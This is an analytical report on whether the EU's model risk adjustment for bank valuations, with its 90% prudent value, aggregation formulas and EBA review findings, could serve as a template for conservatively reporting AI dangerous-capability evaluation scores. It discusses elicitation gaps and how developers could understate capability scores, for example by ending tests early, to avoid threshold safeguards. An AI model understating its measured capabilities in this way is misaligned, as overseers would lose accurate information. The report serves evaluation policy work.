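# Whether the EU's model risk adjustment for bank valuations is a template for reporting AI capability evaluations conservatively

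## What do a bank's model prices and an AI capability score have in common?

Prudent valuation is a requirement of European Union banking law. A bank that carries financial instruments in its accounts at their estimated market value must also estimate how much less it might get for them, and deduct an amount for that uncertainty from its core capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. One part of the requirement, the model risk adjustment, covers instruments that have no firm market price, which the bank must value with a mathematical model.

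AI developers have a similar measurement problem. They test whether a new system could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and the result depends a good deal on how hard and how skilfully the testers try to get the system to perform. The question is whether the banking rule is a usable template for reporting those results cautiously.

### Instruments without a market price

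The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 13 Fair Value Measurement* defines fair value as the price a holder would receive for an asset in an orderly sale between market participants on the day of measurement. Accountants call this an exit price because it is what the bank would get by selling or closing the position, rather than what it paid. Anyone can look up the price of shares in a large company, but many of the contracts that banks write for clients never trade again after the day of signing. The bank must still put a fair value on them by estimating what a hypothetical sale on the day of measurement would fetch, using observable market data as far as it can and the assumptions that buyers would make.

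An ordinary, or "vanilla", call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a fixed date. Vanilla options on big companies' shares trade constantly at public prices. An up-and-out call, a type of barrier option, gives the same right, but the right disappears if the share price rises above a set level before that date. Suppose a bank holds an up-and-out call that nobody quotes a price for. The bank picks a model of how share prices move and calibrates it, which means tuning its parameters until it reproduces today's vanilla prices. It then uses the calibrated model to price the up-and-out call.

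The vanilla prices do not determine the barrier option's price. They carry information about where the share may stand on particular dates, but the barrier option also depends on the path the share takes between those dates. Two models can therefore fit the same vanilla prices and still price the barrier option differently. Hirsa, Courtadon and Madan, in *The Effect of Model Risk on the Valuation of Barrier Options*, treat this disagreement as well known and set out to measure its size by calibrating four models to market prices. The slides of *Calibration Risk for Exotic Options in the Heston model* cite a 2004 study in which Schoutens and colleagues found differences of up to 200% between models. *Calibration Risk* also showed that several plausible ways of calibrating a single model, the widely used Heston model, led to serious price differences.

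That 200% is an extreme, though, and models seem to differ less in everyday practice. Airoldi (2025), who works at the bank Mediobanca, observes in *A High-Level Framework for Practically Model-Independent Pricing* that models calibrated to the same vanilla prices tend to give similar values for exotic contracts. Airoldi accepts that the values can also differ markedly when the models are based on different assumptions about future volatility. The spread is probably narrow for some contracts and very wide for others, and a bank cannot tell which kind it has without running more than one model.

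So two competent banks with the same contract and the same data can honestly book different values. Fusai, Marena and Kyriakou note that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, wants banks to assess explicitly whether complex products need an adjustment for this uncertainty. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/101* (2016) makes the adjustment compulsory. Where it can, the bank gathers valuations from alternative reasonable models and calibrations. The prudent value is the point in that range at which the bank is 90% confident it could exit "at that price or better". The bank then deducts from its core capital an amount based on the gap between fair value and prudent value, called an additional valuation adjustment (AVA). Separate AVAs cover different sources of doubt, such as uncertain market prices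 and the cost of closing a position. The model risk AVA covers the chance that other reasonable models or calibrations would give a lower value.

Suppose a bank books a barrier option at €10 million. Other reasonable models give values from €8.4 million to €10.3 million, and the bank concludes with 90% confidence that it could get at least €8.7 million for the option. The prudent value is then €8.7 million, which is €1.3 million less than the booked value. After allowing for diversification, the bank deducts part of that difference from its core capital. The accounts still show €10 million, because the European Commission uses additional valuation adjustments (AVAs) only to adjust capital.

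### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help to cause serious harm. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of AI scientists, lists the usual subjects: cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research, and the ability to act autonomously. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, argues that developers need such tests to make responsible decisions about training, release and security.

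Evaluators can't let a model attack a real power station, so they work out how the harm might come about and write safer tasks that stand in for it, such as breaking into a practice computer. They then try to get the model to complete these tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes the usual assessment as a variety of these structured tests, followed by analysis of the results.

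The outcome can matter a great deal because many developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have promised, or are legally required, to apply stronger safeguards. Song and colleagues give the example of a system that could substantially help malicious users conduct cyberattacks, which a developer might treat as an unacceptable risk. The headline score is the single result that an evaluation report presents as the model's capability, and it is the figure a reader would compare with the threshold.

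That score always depends on the test setup as well as the model. A language model on its own only produces text. To break into a practice computer, it needs instructions (the prompt), tools such as a command line, and a scaffold, which is software that feeds the result of each step back to the model and lets it plan the next one. The testers decide how much computing power to use, which limits how many steps and attempts the model gets. They may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further for that kind of task. Getting the model to show the most it can do is called elicitation, and one combination of all these is an elicitation setup. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that lists "prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage" as ways to overcome refusals and avoid underestimating the model.

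The same model can score differently under different setups. In a bare loop, a model that misreads an error message may continue down the wrong path until its budget runs out. If the setup includes a stage in which the model reviews its own progress, it may notice the mistake and recover. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran models through the same general-assistant questions under three setups, called scaffolds. One model's accuracy varied by as much as 28 percentage points, although the plainest scaffold also had a different set of tools. Starace calls a score obtained with a single scaffold a "scaffold-conditional estimate".

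The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and what it could score with better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) traces the idea to three organisations that test AI systems: Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Apollo's version was that models which fail without tools or a scaffold often succeed once testers provide them. Testers can measure how much one setup adds over another, but not the whole gap, because nobody knows what the best possible elicitation would produce. Starace notes that METR therefore treats its published results as reasonable lower bounds.

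Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has 100 hacking tasks and has set its capability threshold at 50. The model completes 38 in a simple loop. An engineer then spends two weeks improving the scaffold, and the same model completes 55 of them. The elicitation gap of the first result was at least 17 tasks, and a report with 38 as its headline score would have wrongly placed the model below the threshold.

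### One number and the choices behind it

In both fields, a single reported number represents a range of values, and much of that range comes from the measurer's choices.

| | Bank | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The reported number | Fair value | Headline score |
| The choices behind it | Model and calibration | Elicitation setup |
| What the number should estimate | Exit price | The most the model can do |
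| The cautious number | Prudent value | Adjusted score: a headline score raised to allow for stronger elicitation |
| What depends on it | Core capital | Whether the model reaches a capability threshold |

A reader who has only the number cannot recover the range. One solution is to publish the range. Rowe, in *Prudent valuation vs confidence accounting*, observes that people find a single number easier to grasp and remember than several, and argues that explicit estimates of uncertainty would serve banking better than prudent values do. An evaluator could likewise report the scores from every setup, which would be better than reporting only 38. But applying a threshold requires a yes or no, so someone eventually has to pick a point in the range, and it matters who picks it and by what rule.

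The measurer may gain from making favourable choices. A higher fair value raises a bank's reported profit and capital. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes that banks have also chosen favourable assumptions for their internal models to lower their risk-weighted assets, a related figure that determines how much capital they need. A developer whose model scores low on a dangerous capability avoids the expense of stronger safeguards, and perhaps a delayed release. Song and colleagues want evaluators to keep test materials secure and up to date partly to make them harder for developers to game.

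The developer's temptation is the more awkward of the two because giving in to it takes no effort. A bank that wants a flattering value has to choose a model that produces one and defend it to auditors and supervisors. A developer can get a flattering score by ending its tests early, and a small computing budget and a busy team can make this happen without anyone intending it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) judged it extremely likely that evaluations of the time would either miss important routes to harm or fail to draw out everything the systems could do. Developers do build good scaffolds to get high scores on commercial benchmarks, but this only helps if they use the same scaffolds in dangerous-capability tests.

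### Earlier borrowings from bank regulation

The comparison between prudent valuation and capability scores is this report's own analysis. No published work appears to apply prudent valuation to AI evaluations, although several authors have applied other parts of bank regulation to AI.

Mehta comes nearest to prudent valuation for AI, mapping six mechanisms from Basel III, the banking reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, onto AI developers. One measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make a model misbehave, weighted by the tester's independence and access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts in full, while an hour with only the public interface counts for a fifth, though Mehta calls these weights placeholders. A model with few weighted hours carries more uncertainty and must meet stricter requirements, much as a lender discounts collateral with a volatile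 price. Like prudent valuation, this penalises the measurer for uncertainty, but it measures the effort that went into testing. Two models with equal hours could have very different spreads of scores, and the framework leaves the headline score unchanged. Mehta also concedes that the framework could import "the appearance of rigour" from banking without the conditions that make the banking tools work.

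In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve staff writing in a personal capacity, apply model risk management to AI systems that take actions. Model risk management is how banks check and govern the models they rely on. Nagaraj and Lee think much of the governance carries over but capital does not, because a reserve can cover a financial loss but cannot recall a stolen dataset, and there is no agreed rate for converting exposed customer records into euros. Their objection to holding a reserve against harm leaves open whether one could adjust a test score, which has a single unit and is not used to compensate anyone. It does mean that an AI version of the AVA could not end in a deduction from capital, as the bank's does.

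Two other works are less closely related. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) covers the generative AI that banks themselves use. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study for Microsoft, Judge examines bank stress tests, in which a regulator sets out a severe recession and calculates how a bank would fare. Prudent valuation is closer to the evaluator's problem because it concerns how wrong today's number might already be, rather than what would happen in a bad future.

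### Which way caution points

The cautious number is the lower one for an asset but the higher one for a dangerous capability. The bank with the barrier option lowers its valuation from €10 million towards €8.7 million, while the developer who measured 38 ought to raise the score.

Caution means a lower value for a bank's assets but a higher score for an AI capability. This reversal is a small obstacle, because banks also hold liabilities at fair value, and a cautious bank already assumes the higher figure for those in case getting rid of them costs more than it expects. The two cases differ more in where the cautious end of the range comes from. A bank's low valuations come from models that it or its competitors already have, so it can run them right away, while the high scores that should worry an evaluator may come from a setup that nobody has built yet. In the invented example, the top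 of the measured range is 55, but another month's work on the scaffold might give 70.

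## How is the EU model risk adjustment calculated?

The adjustment is based on the Capital Requirements Regulation, the EU's 2013 law on how much capital banks must hold. Article 105 lists the valuation adjustments a bank must consider so that its valuations reach an "appropriate degree of certainty". Under Article 34, the bank deducts the total from its core capital, legally called Common Equity Tier 1. Article 105 refers only to the trading book, the positions a bank holds to trade, but Article 34 applies the same standards to all assets at fair value. The European Commission concludes that the two articles together cover every financial instrument and commodity carried at fair value.

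Neither article gives a number for the degree of certainty. The lawmakers left the details to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts technical banking rules, and the European Commission, which turns those drafts into binding law.

### How the figure became 90%

The EBA's *Discussion Paper on Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on prudent valuation* (November 2012), which set out its first ideas, traces the need for the rule to the crisis that began in 2007, when trading dried up in several markets and banks could not tell what their positions were worth. It gives the example of two cases, one where a security is equally likely to be worth anything between 79 and 81, and another where the range is 70 to 90. The average is 80 in both cases, so booking the average hides the difference in uncertainty. A cautious value shows it, because the holder can be 90% confident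 of getting at least 79.2 in the first case but only 72 in the second.

At that stage the EBA proposed a confidence level of 95%. It expected practical problems with a very high level, such as the 99% used elsewhere in banking rules. With a low level, each adjustment would have been small enough for banks to simply add them up, but the adjustments would hardly have grown as uncertainty increased. The EBA consulted on a draft in July 2013 and ran an impact study alongside it. Its final draft lowered the level to 90%, which raises the cautious value in the wide case from 71 to 72.

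The EBA published its final draft of the standards in March 2014 and revised it in January 2015, according to the law firm CMS's *EBA Final draft regulatory technical standards on prudent valuation* (2015). The revision only replaced "volatility" with "variance" in two articles, neither of which concerns model risk. The European Commission adopted the text in October 2015 and published it in January 2016 as Delegated Regulation 2016/101, which took effect the following month.

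In a footnote to the revised draft, the EBA (2015) accepts that for most positions with uncertain values, a bank cannot statistically achieve any specified level of certainty. The EBA kept the 90% anyway because it thought a common target was the best way to get banks to interpret "prudent" consistently. The 90% is therefore a guide to how cautious banks' judgement should be, and the EBA never expected it to usually be a measured probability.

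Large banks must use the core approach and calculate additional valuation adjustments (AVAs) every quarter for market price uncertainty, close-out costs, model risk, unearned credit spreads, investing and funding costs, concentrated positions, future administrative costs, early termination and operational risk. A bank with less than €15 billion of fair-valued assets and liabilities may instead use the simplified approach and deduct 0.1% of their total value, without comparing any models.

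### Which doubts count as model risk

Article 11 of the delegated regulation covers model risk. The bank estimates one additional valuation adjustment (AVA) for each valuation model, so if it prices 300 barrier options with the same model, it can treat them as one portfolio. The article applies where market participants use different models or calibrations for a product and the product has no firm exit price. If another dealer is ready to buy at a known price, differences between the models don't matter.

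The reference to market participants makes sense because the price a bank gets depends on how the buyer values the contract, probably using its own model. A bank therefore can't consider only the models its own traders prefer. By the same logic, a model that exists only in an academic journal arguably doesn't count, however well it fits the data.

In 2012 the EBA wanted banks to compare valuations from the "full spectrum" of modelling and calibration approaches. The final regulation narrows this to "alternative appropriate modelling and calibration approaches". The European Commission did not define "appropriate" or set a minimum number of alternatives. Each bank decides which approaches to use and how many, under the controls described below.

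Article 11 also excludes uncertainty about market inputs, which a bank must deal with under Article 9, on market price uncertainty. For example, to price a barrier option, a bank needs to know the volatility that vanilla option prices imply for the share. If one broker's quotes imply 20% and another's imply 22%, that uncertainty falls under Article 9. Model risk is the difference that remains when two banks use the same volatility and still arrive at different prices.

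The EBA's final draft includes a worked example of Article 9 for a portfolio of interest rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange fixed for variable interest payments. The bank values the swaps with a curve of 24 interest rates, for periods from one day to 50 years. For periods up to two years, there are enough firm prices that the uncertainty is zero. For three to seven years, brokers' prices differ a little. From 25 years onwards, the only source is a pricing service with three contributors, which the bank considers too few. It therefore estimates a range from how much those rates have moved in the past. The range is 0.03 percentage points wide for the three-year rate and 0.08 for the 50-year rate.

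The bank then applies the unfavourable end of each range to its exposures and gets an AVA of €57,185. The regulation allows the bank to simplify the curve by merging neighbouring rates, as long as the simplified curve still tracks the portfolio's gains and losses closely. Using seven rates instead of the full curve, and pairing off some opposite exposures, the EBA gets €29,690, which is 48% lower for the same swaps and market data. The EBA gave a similar example for close-out costs but none for model risk, where the bank has more choices to make and less data to check them against.

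The division between Articles 9 and 11 is also unclear, and price differences between calibrations of the Heston model could fall under either. Article 11 counts differences between "model calibrations" as model risk, but it excludes risk from "calibrations from market derived parameters", and the Heston model's parameters come from market prices. The most sensible reading is probably that Article 9 covers uncertainty about the market data and Article 11 covers uncertainty about how to fit a model to them. A bank that divides them differently could count the same uncertainty twice or leave it out.

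### Finding the prudent value

Once the bank has a range of valuations from its alternative models, it must find the point that gives it 90% confidence. The regulation contains no formula for this.

Suppose a bank has booked an instrument at a fair value of 100, and ten alternative models value it at 102, 101, 100, 99, 98, 97, 96, 95, 93 and 90. The simplest method is to give each model equal weight, although the regulation does not prescribe this. Nine of the ten values are 93 or higher, so the prudent value is 93, which is 7 below fair value.

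Counting models in this way treats the buyer as equally likely to use any of them, but a bank may have good reason to think otherwise. If most dealers use the model that gives 95 and hardly anyone uses the one that gives 102, the equal weights are wrong. The two models that value the instrument above 100 have little influence on the result, because it depends only on how many models give a value below a given price.

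The choice of models has a large effect, even when the instrument and the confidence level stay the same. If the bank decides that the models giving 93 and 90 are not appropriate, eight remain. Seven out of eight is only 87.5%, so the bank needs a value that all eight reach, which is 95, and the gap shrinks to 5. If instead a supervisor persuades the bank to add two models to the original ten, giving 88 and 86, then eleven of the twelve give 88 or more. That is about 92%, so the prudent value is 88 and the gap is 12.

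If the bank owed this instrument instead of owning it, it would take the prudent value from the high end of the range. Nine of the original ten models give 101 or less, so the prudent value would be 101 and the gap only 1. The adjustment is much larger for the owner than for the debtor because most of the models give values below the booked one.

### From the gap to the deduction

The bank does not deduct the whole gap. The Annex to the regulation has two formulas for combining the AVAs within a category, and the European Commission applies them to model risk, market price uncertainty and close-out costs. Under Method 1, the contribution of each position or portfolio is:

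AVA = (1 − α) × (FV − PV)

FV is the fair value, PV is the prudent value and α is the aggregation factor, which is 50% (it was temporarily 66% until the end of 2020). The bank adds up the contributions to get the total for model risk. In the ten-model example, the deduction is 0.5 × (100 − 93) = 3.5.

So the deduction covers only half the distance to the prudent value. After deducting 3.5, the bank has in effect valued the instrument at 96.5 for capital purposes, and only six of the ten models give a value at least that high. If the models are weighted equally, confidence in that value is 60%, below the rule's 90% target.

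The European Commission justifies the reduction by diversification. A bank with many positions is unlikely to get a bad price on all of them together, so adding up the full gaps would overstate what it might lose. That argument is sound, but how much the bank should take off depends on the portfolio. Consider n positions of equal size with normally distributed errors, a fair value equal to the average in each case, and a correlation of ρ between any two errors. The gap for the whole portfolio, at the same confidence level, is then the sum of the separate gaps multiplied by:

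√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With four independent positions this comes to 0.5, so the Annex gives the right answer. With a hundred independent positions it comes to 0.1, which makes the Annex far too strict. With a single position it is 1, and the Annex still takes off half the gap although there is nothing to diversify. With a hundred positions that have a correlation of 0.25, it is about 0.51. Errors in pricing models could well be correlated, since many of the models share assumptions about volatility. The real calculation would need correlations that nobody can observe. The fixed 50% avoids this problem but is wrong for most portfolios.

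Method 2 gives a different result for banks whose fair value is not in the middle of the range. Its formula is:

AVA = max{0, (FV − PV) − α × (EV − PV)}

EV is the expected value, an average taken from the range of possible values. The ten valuations average 97.1, so the bank subtracts half of 97.1 − 93, or 2.05, from 7, which leaves a deduction of 4.95. Method 2 therefore gives this bank a larger deduction than Method 1, because the bank booked the instrument above the average.

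A bank that had booked the position at 96 would prefer Method 2. Its fair value would be 3 above the prudent value, and the deduction would be 0.95 under Method 2 instead of 1.5 under Method 1. The Commission wanted this result, because under Method 1 a bank that already books cautious values has smaller gaps between fair and prudent value and so gets a smaller diversification benefit. At a fair value of 95 or less, Method 2 gives no deduction, although 95 is still above the prudent value.

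### Adjustments the bank has already made

Banks often reduce a model's output before they book it. Under Article 8, the reduction counts towards the AVA only if it addresses the same source of uncertainty. Suppose the bank's model had valued the instrument at 102, and the bank took off 2 for model risk and booked it at 100. The prudent value is 9 below the model's output, but the bank has already taken off 2, so the gap for the AVA is still 7. If the bank had taken off the 2 as part of a general reserve that it could not link to model risk, it would have to ignore that reserve. The gap would then be 9 and the deduction 4.5.

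In 2012 the EBA also distinguished this kind of reserve from a correction for a model that the bank knows to be wrong. If a model leaves out a dividend, for example, the missing amount belongs in the fair value. The bank should not count that correction as a reserve for model risk, because fixing a known error doesn't reduce the doubt about which model is right.

AVAs can never be negative, either for a single position or for a whole category. If the bank booked a second instrument at 92 and its prudent value was 93, the bank could not use the extra 1 to reduce the gap of 7 on the first. Article 8 also scales the adjustment down when a change in an instrument's value would only partly affect core capital, as can happen when the bank uses special accounting for hedges.

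### When the bank cannot build a range

For some products a bank has no realistic way to run a set of alternative models. It must then use an expert-based approach, which means estimating the AVA by judgement. The regulation lists five things for the bank to consider:

- how complex the products are
- how many different mathematical approaches and non-market parameters are possible
- how far the market is "one way", with most dealers wanting to be on the same side
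- whether the products carry risks that the bank cannot hedge
- how well the model captures the way the products pay out

A one-way market matters because a dealer that wants to exit a position needs someone to take the other side. If every bank has sold the same product to its clients and wants to reduce its exposure, a model can produce a reasonable price at which nobody will trade.

The regulation gives no weights for the five factors. In 2012 the EBA suggested that banks score each model and attach a charge to the score, and such a scorecard would also fit the final text. Banks must also consider other evidence, such as prices of similar products, deliberately cautious inputs, and natural limits on an instrument's value.

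The EBA's example of a natural limit is a Bermudan swaption, which gives its holder the right to enter an interest rate swap on any one of several dates. A European swaption gives the same right on one date only. The Bermudan swaption must be worth at least as much as the most expensive European swaption on those dates for a swap with the same end date, because its holder can always wait until that European swaption's exercise date. A bank that owns a Bermudan swaption therefore has a lower bound on its value that does not depend on which Bermudan model is right.

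A bank could easily use expert judgement to understate its AVAs, so the regulation includes two checks. The bank must tell its supervisor which models it uses the expert-based approach for and explain the method. Once a year it must also test the method on a material sample of models for which it does have a range. If the ranges give AVAs of €6 million for the sample and the expert method gives €4.5 million, the expert method is probably too lenient.

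This comparison is useful because it tests expert judgement, but it can only include models for which the bank was able to build a range. These are likely to be the easier ones, so an expert method that works well on them may still underestimate the risk of a product so unusual that the bank has no second model. The regulation also doesn't specify how close the two sets of figures must be, or what the bank must do if they differ.

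If a bank cannot apply the normal AVA rules to a position, it must use the fall-back approach in Article 7. For a derivative, the charge is all of the net unrealised profit plus 10% of the notional value, the amount used to calculate the contract's payments. For other instruments, it is all of the unrealised profit plus 25% of the rest of the fair value.

The barrier option from the previous section had a fair value of €10 million and a prudent value of €8.7 million, so Method 1 gives a model risk deduction of €650,000. The fall-back charge is much larger. If the option has a notional value of €50 million and has gained €3 million since the bank bought it, the charge is €3 million plus €5 million, or €8 million, which is most of its fair value. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the fall-back charge appears to replace the other AVAs on the position as well as the one for model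 risk. For a bond with a fair value of €10 million and an unrealised profit of €1 million, the fall-back charge would be €3.25 million.

The Annex formulas don't apply to the fall-back charge, so the bank doesn't get the 50% reduction either. A bank that can't measure its uncertainty faces a charge many times larger than one that can, which gives it a good reason to build the second model.

### Who checks the work

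Since so much depends on the bank's own choices, Article 18 of the regulation requires the bank to document its methods, including which method it prefers for each product and how it applies expert judgement. Senior managers must review and approve this documentation at least once a year. The bank must also keep records detailed enough to analyse individual AVAs, and give senior managers information from the process so that they understand how uncertain the valuations are.

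Article 19 requires a control unit that is independent of the risk-takers to authorise the AVAs and then monitor them. The bank must keep a complete inventory of its products and assign every position to one of them, so that a trader can't move an awkward contract outside the process. For each product, the trading side and the control side must both approve the valuation method and certify that it matches actual practice.

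The bank must review how its valuation models perform at least once a year, and it must decide in advance, using observed market data, when a model is no longer good enough. When it makes a new trade, it compares the price with its valuations of similar positions to see whether those valuations are still prudent. This check uses real prices from outside the bank, but there may be very few for the products with the most model risk.

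### What the supervisor sees

Banks used to report only one total for all their AVAs. The EBA argued that the new regulation justified more detail, and the reporting rules now include a template for model risk, C 32.03. A bank's question to the EBA, published as *Prudent Valuation*, cites the instruction to list the 20 largest individual model risk AVAs.

The column instructions in the 2020 version of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 680/2014* (2014) require one row per entry. The row below shows the main items, with invented figures for a model that prices barrier options.

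| What the bank enters | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Rank by size of AVA | 4 |
| Internal name of the model | EQ-BARRIER-2 |
| Risk category | Equities |
| Product | Barrier options on single shares |
| Price observations in the last 12 months | 1–6 |
| Model risk AVA before diversification | €1.3 million |
| Part of the AVA from the expert-based approach | €0 |
| Fair value of the assets the model prices | €10 million |
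| Difference found in the independent price check | €0.2 million |
| Share of positions that the price check covers | 40% |
| Fair value adjustments already made | €0.4 million |

Further columns cover liabilities, the use of Method 2 and adjustments to profit on the first day of a trade. A price observation counts only if the bank traded at that price, the bank can verify that others did, or a dealer committed to it. For the independent price check, staff compare the trading system's values with the best outside data. Only prices for the same product count, so a bank can't claim a good match just because its model reproduces the price of a simpler one.

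A supervisor can use these entries to question suspicious results, such as a small AVA on a large portfolio with no price observations or a large difference in the price check. But the template has no column for the alternative models the bank ran, how many there were or what values they gave. In the ten-model example, a supervisor would see the gap of 7 but not the ten valuations behind it. To find out whether the bank had left out the models that gave 93 and 90, the supervisor would have to examine the bank's own records.

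The European Commission has replaced the reporting rules since 2020 but kept template C 32.03. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/3117* (2024) still requires banks to file the template if they use the core approach and exceed the €15 billion threshold. A December 2025 amendment deals with operational and market risk reporting, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Own funds requirements for market risk* (2025).

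In April 2026 the EBA's *Revisions to the ITS on supervisory reporting* (2026) proposed deleting the template, along with the one for concentrated positions, as part of a programme to make reporting cheaper. AFME, which represents banks in Europe's wholesale financial markets, welcomed the proposal as "a genuine simplification". The accounting firm BDO (2026) expects reporting under the revised rules to start with figures for 30 September 2027, and banks must keep filing the template until then. Deleting it would not change the calculation or the deduction, but supervisors would lose the standard list showing which models the uncertainty comes from.

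## Has the adjustment worked as intended in banks?

The EBA wanted banks to be cautious about uncertain values and to all interpret "prudent" in the same way. The record on consistency is disappointing, and there is hardly any public evidence on whether prudent values are cautious enough.

Most of what outsiders know comes from a review that the EBA published as a consultation paper in January 2024, about eight years after the regulation took effect. The EBA (2024) concluded that banks' practices had converged only in part. It proposed amendments that it said would make banks apply the rules more uniformly and reduce the variability it had observed in their additional valuation adjustments (AVAs).

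### Is the 90% accurate?

The most direct test would compare prudent values with the prices banks later got. If a bank sold 200 positions in a year, about 20 of them should have fetched less than their prudent value. If 60 did, the bank's prudent values were too high. The problems in the EBA's *Public hearing on amendments to the RTS on Prudent Valuation* (2024), a slide presentation of the review, all concern banks' methods, data and incentives, and none comes from a test like this.

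The test would be hard to run for model risk. Banks rarely sell the contracts that depend most on a model, those they do sell are probably easier to value, and the market moves between the last valuation and the sale. But without the test, nobody can tell whether a bank's "90%" is closer to 95% or 70%. The presentation also gives no total for model risk AVAs across EU banks, so it is hard to judge how much capital the problems below involve.

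### Where banks differ

A bank is supposed to use expert judgement only where it can't build a range of valuations. The EBA found "excessive use of the expert-based approach" by banks that could have built a range. This is unsurprising, since judgement takes less work than running several models and is much harder for a supervisor to dispute. The EBA's remedy would require a bank to show that it could not get accurate, sufficient and reliable data with reasonable effort.

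Some banks also based their ranges on poor data sources or on historical data, although the prudent value should reflect the market on the day of measurement. A range based on data from a calm period is too narrow if the market has since become volatile. The proposals would require data from the reporting date, or from less than a month before it if the bank corrects for changes since then.

Some banks also used both formulas for combining AVAs, which the EBA said may be seen as cherry picking. The ten-model example from the previous section shows how this works. Suppose a bank holds two similar instruments, one booked at 100 and the other at 96. Each has a prudent value of 93 and an average model value of 97.1.

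| | Booked at 100 | Booked at 96 | Total deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 for both | 3.50 | 1.50 | 5.00 |
| Method 2 for both | 4.95 | 0.95 | 5.90 |
| The cheaper method for each | 3.50 | 0.95 | 4.45 |

By choosing separately for each instrument, the bank deducts less than it would with either method alone, and its uncertainty hasn't changed at all.

Method 2 is also weak because it depends on the instrument's "expected value", and banks do not agree on what that means. If the bank in the example decided that the expected value was 99 instead of 97.1, its deduction for the instrument at 96 would fall from 0.95 to zero. A zero deduction implies that the booked value is already prudent, and the EBA found that banks could not prove this. Few EU banks use Method 2, so the total effect is probably small.

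Simplifying the market data is likely to matter more. In the EBA's swap example, merging neighbouring interest rates and pairing off some opposite exposures cut the AVA by 48%. The EBA found that some banks made aggressive assumptions when they dropped parameters and so underestimated their AVAs. These AVAs cover market price uncertainty and close-out costs rather than model risk, but the problem is closely related because the bank chooses how to represent the uncertainty, and that choice can make the AVA much smaller.

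Banks could also lower their reported AVAs by reducing positions just before each quarterly calculation, and the EBA was worried about this "possible window-dressing". For example, a bank could reduce a position with a large AVA in the last week of March and rebuild it in April, and the quarterly figures would not show the change. The EBA does not say how often this happens.

### A penalty that supervisors hesitated to use

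The fall-back charge should prevent a lot of this. For the barrier option in the previous section, it was €8 million, about twelve times the model risk deduction.

The EBA found that supervisors hesitated to impose the charge because it was so large. A supervisor who thinks a bank's expert method is somewhat weak has to choose between accepting the bank's figure and imposing a charge out of proportion to the fault. If supervisors usually accept the figure, banks risk little by using a weak method. A smaller charge of, say, €2 million might deter banks better because supervisors would be more willing to impose it.

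### How the formula penalises careful accounting

The most awkward finding is that banks that already reduce a model's output in their accounts to allow for uncertainty can end up with a larger total deduction than banks that don't. In an example from the EBA, the total is 32.5 for a bank that makes such a reduction and 25 for one that makes none.

These figures are consistent with two banks that hold the same instrument, use the same model and agree that the prudent value is 50 below the model's output. One bank deducts 15 in its accounts and the other deducts nothing.

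| | Bank that adjusts | Bank that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output minus prudent value | 50 | 50 |
| Adjustment in the accounts | 15 | 0 |
| Remaining gap | 35 | 50 |
| AVA under Method 1, with α at 50% | 17.5 | 25 |
| Total taken off | 32.5 | 25 |

Method 1 causes the difference because it halves whatever gap remains after the accounting adjustment. The careful bank bears the full 15 and gets the diversification discount only on the other 35. The careless bank gets the discount on all 50. In general, if G is the distance from the model's output to the prudent value and A is the accounting adjustment, the total is:

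A + (1 − α) × (G − A) = (1 − α) × G + α × A

So with α at 50%, each extra euro that a bank takes off a valuation in its accounts out of caution reduces its capital by 50 cents. It also lowers reported profit, which an AVA does not.

Method 2 avoids this problem. If both banks use the model's output as the expected value, the formula subtracts 25 (half of 50) from each bank's remaining gap. The careful bank's AVA is then 35 − 25 = 10, which brings its total to 25, the same as the other bank's. Method 2 was therefore a reasonable idea, but one of its inputs was undefined. The EBA proposes to drop it, and would then have to correct the incentive another way.

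It proposes to do this by setting α to zero for a bank that makes no eligible accounting adjustment, or makes one that is too low by market standards. The bank that doesn't adjust would then face an AVA of 50, while the careful bank would still have 32.5 taken off, so the careful bank would have the advantage. If α were zero for both banks, each would have a total of 50 taken off and neither would gain from its accounting.

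Under this solution, a small shortfall in the adjustment can make a bank's total much larger. If the market standard is an adjustment of 15, a bank that books 14 loses the whole discount and has a total of 50, while a bank that books 15 has a total of 32.5. Supervisors would also have to determine the standard, which would be hardest for unusual contracts that few banks hold, where model risk is greatest.

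The EBA handles a related problem more neatly. Some banks don't change the fair value when their independent price check shows a difference. Suppose the check shows that the €10 million barrier option is worth €200,000 less than its booked value, and its prudent value is €8.7 million. A bank that ignores the check deducts half of the €1.3 million gap between the booked and prudent values, or €650,000. A bank that corrects its accounts loses €200,000 there and deducts half of the remaining €1.1 million, for a total of €750,000. The EBA would remove the 50% discount only from the €200,000 that the first bank ignored, so that bank would lose €750,000 too.

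### Lower deductions in the pandemic

The largest change to the rule so far came in 2020. When COVID-19 spread, prices became extremely volatile and dealers' quotes moved further apart. The EBA acknowledged that AVAs are supposed to rise in such conditions, but it judged the increase excessive and proposed raising α from 50% to 66% until the end of the year, so that banks would deduct 34% of each gap instead of 50%. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Amends Technical Standards on Prudent Valuation in Response to COVID-19* (2020), the change applied from 26 June, in time for banks' end-of-June reports.

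In the ten-model example, the deduction falls from 3.5 to 2.38. If the pandemic had widened the gap from 7 to 10, the bank would have deducted 3.4, less than before the crisis, even though its uncertainty had grown by more than 40%. The deduction would have been larger than under the old factor only if the gap had grown by more than 47%.

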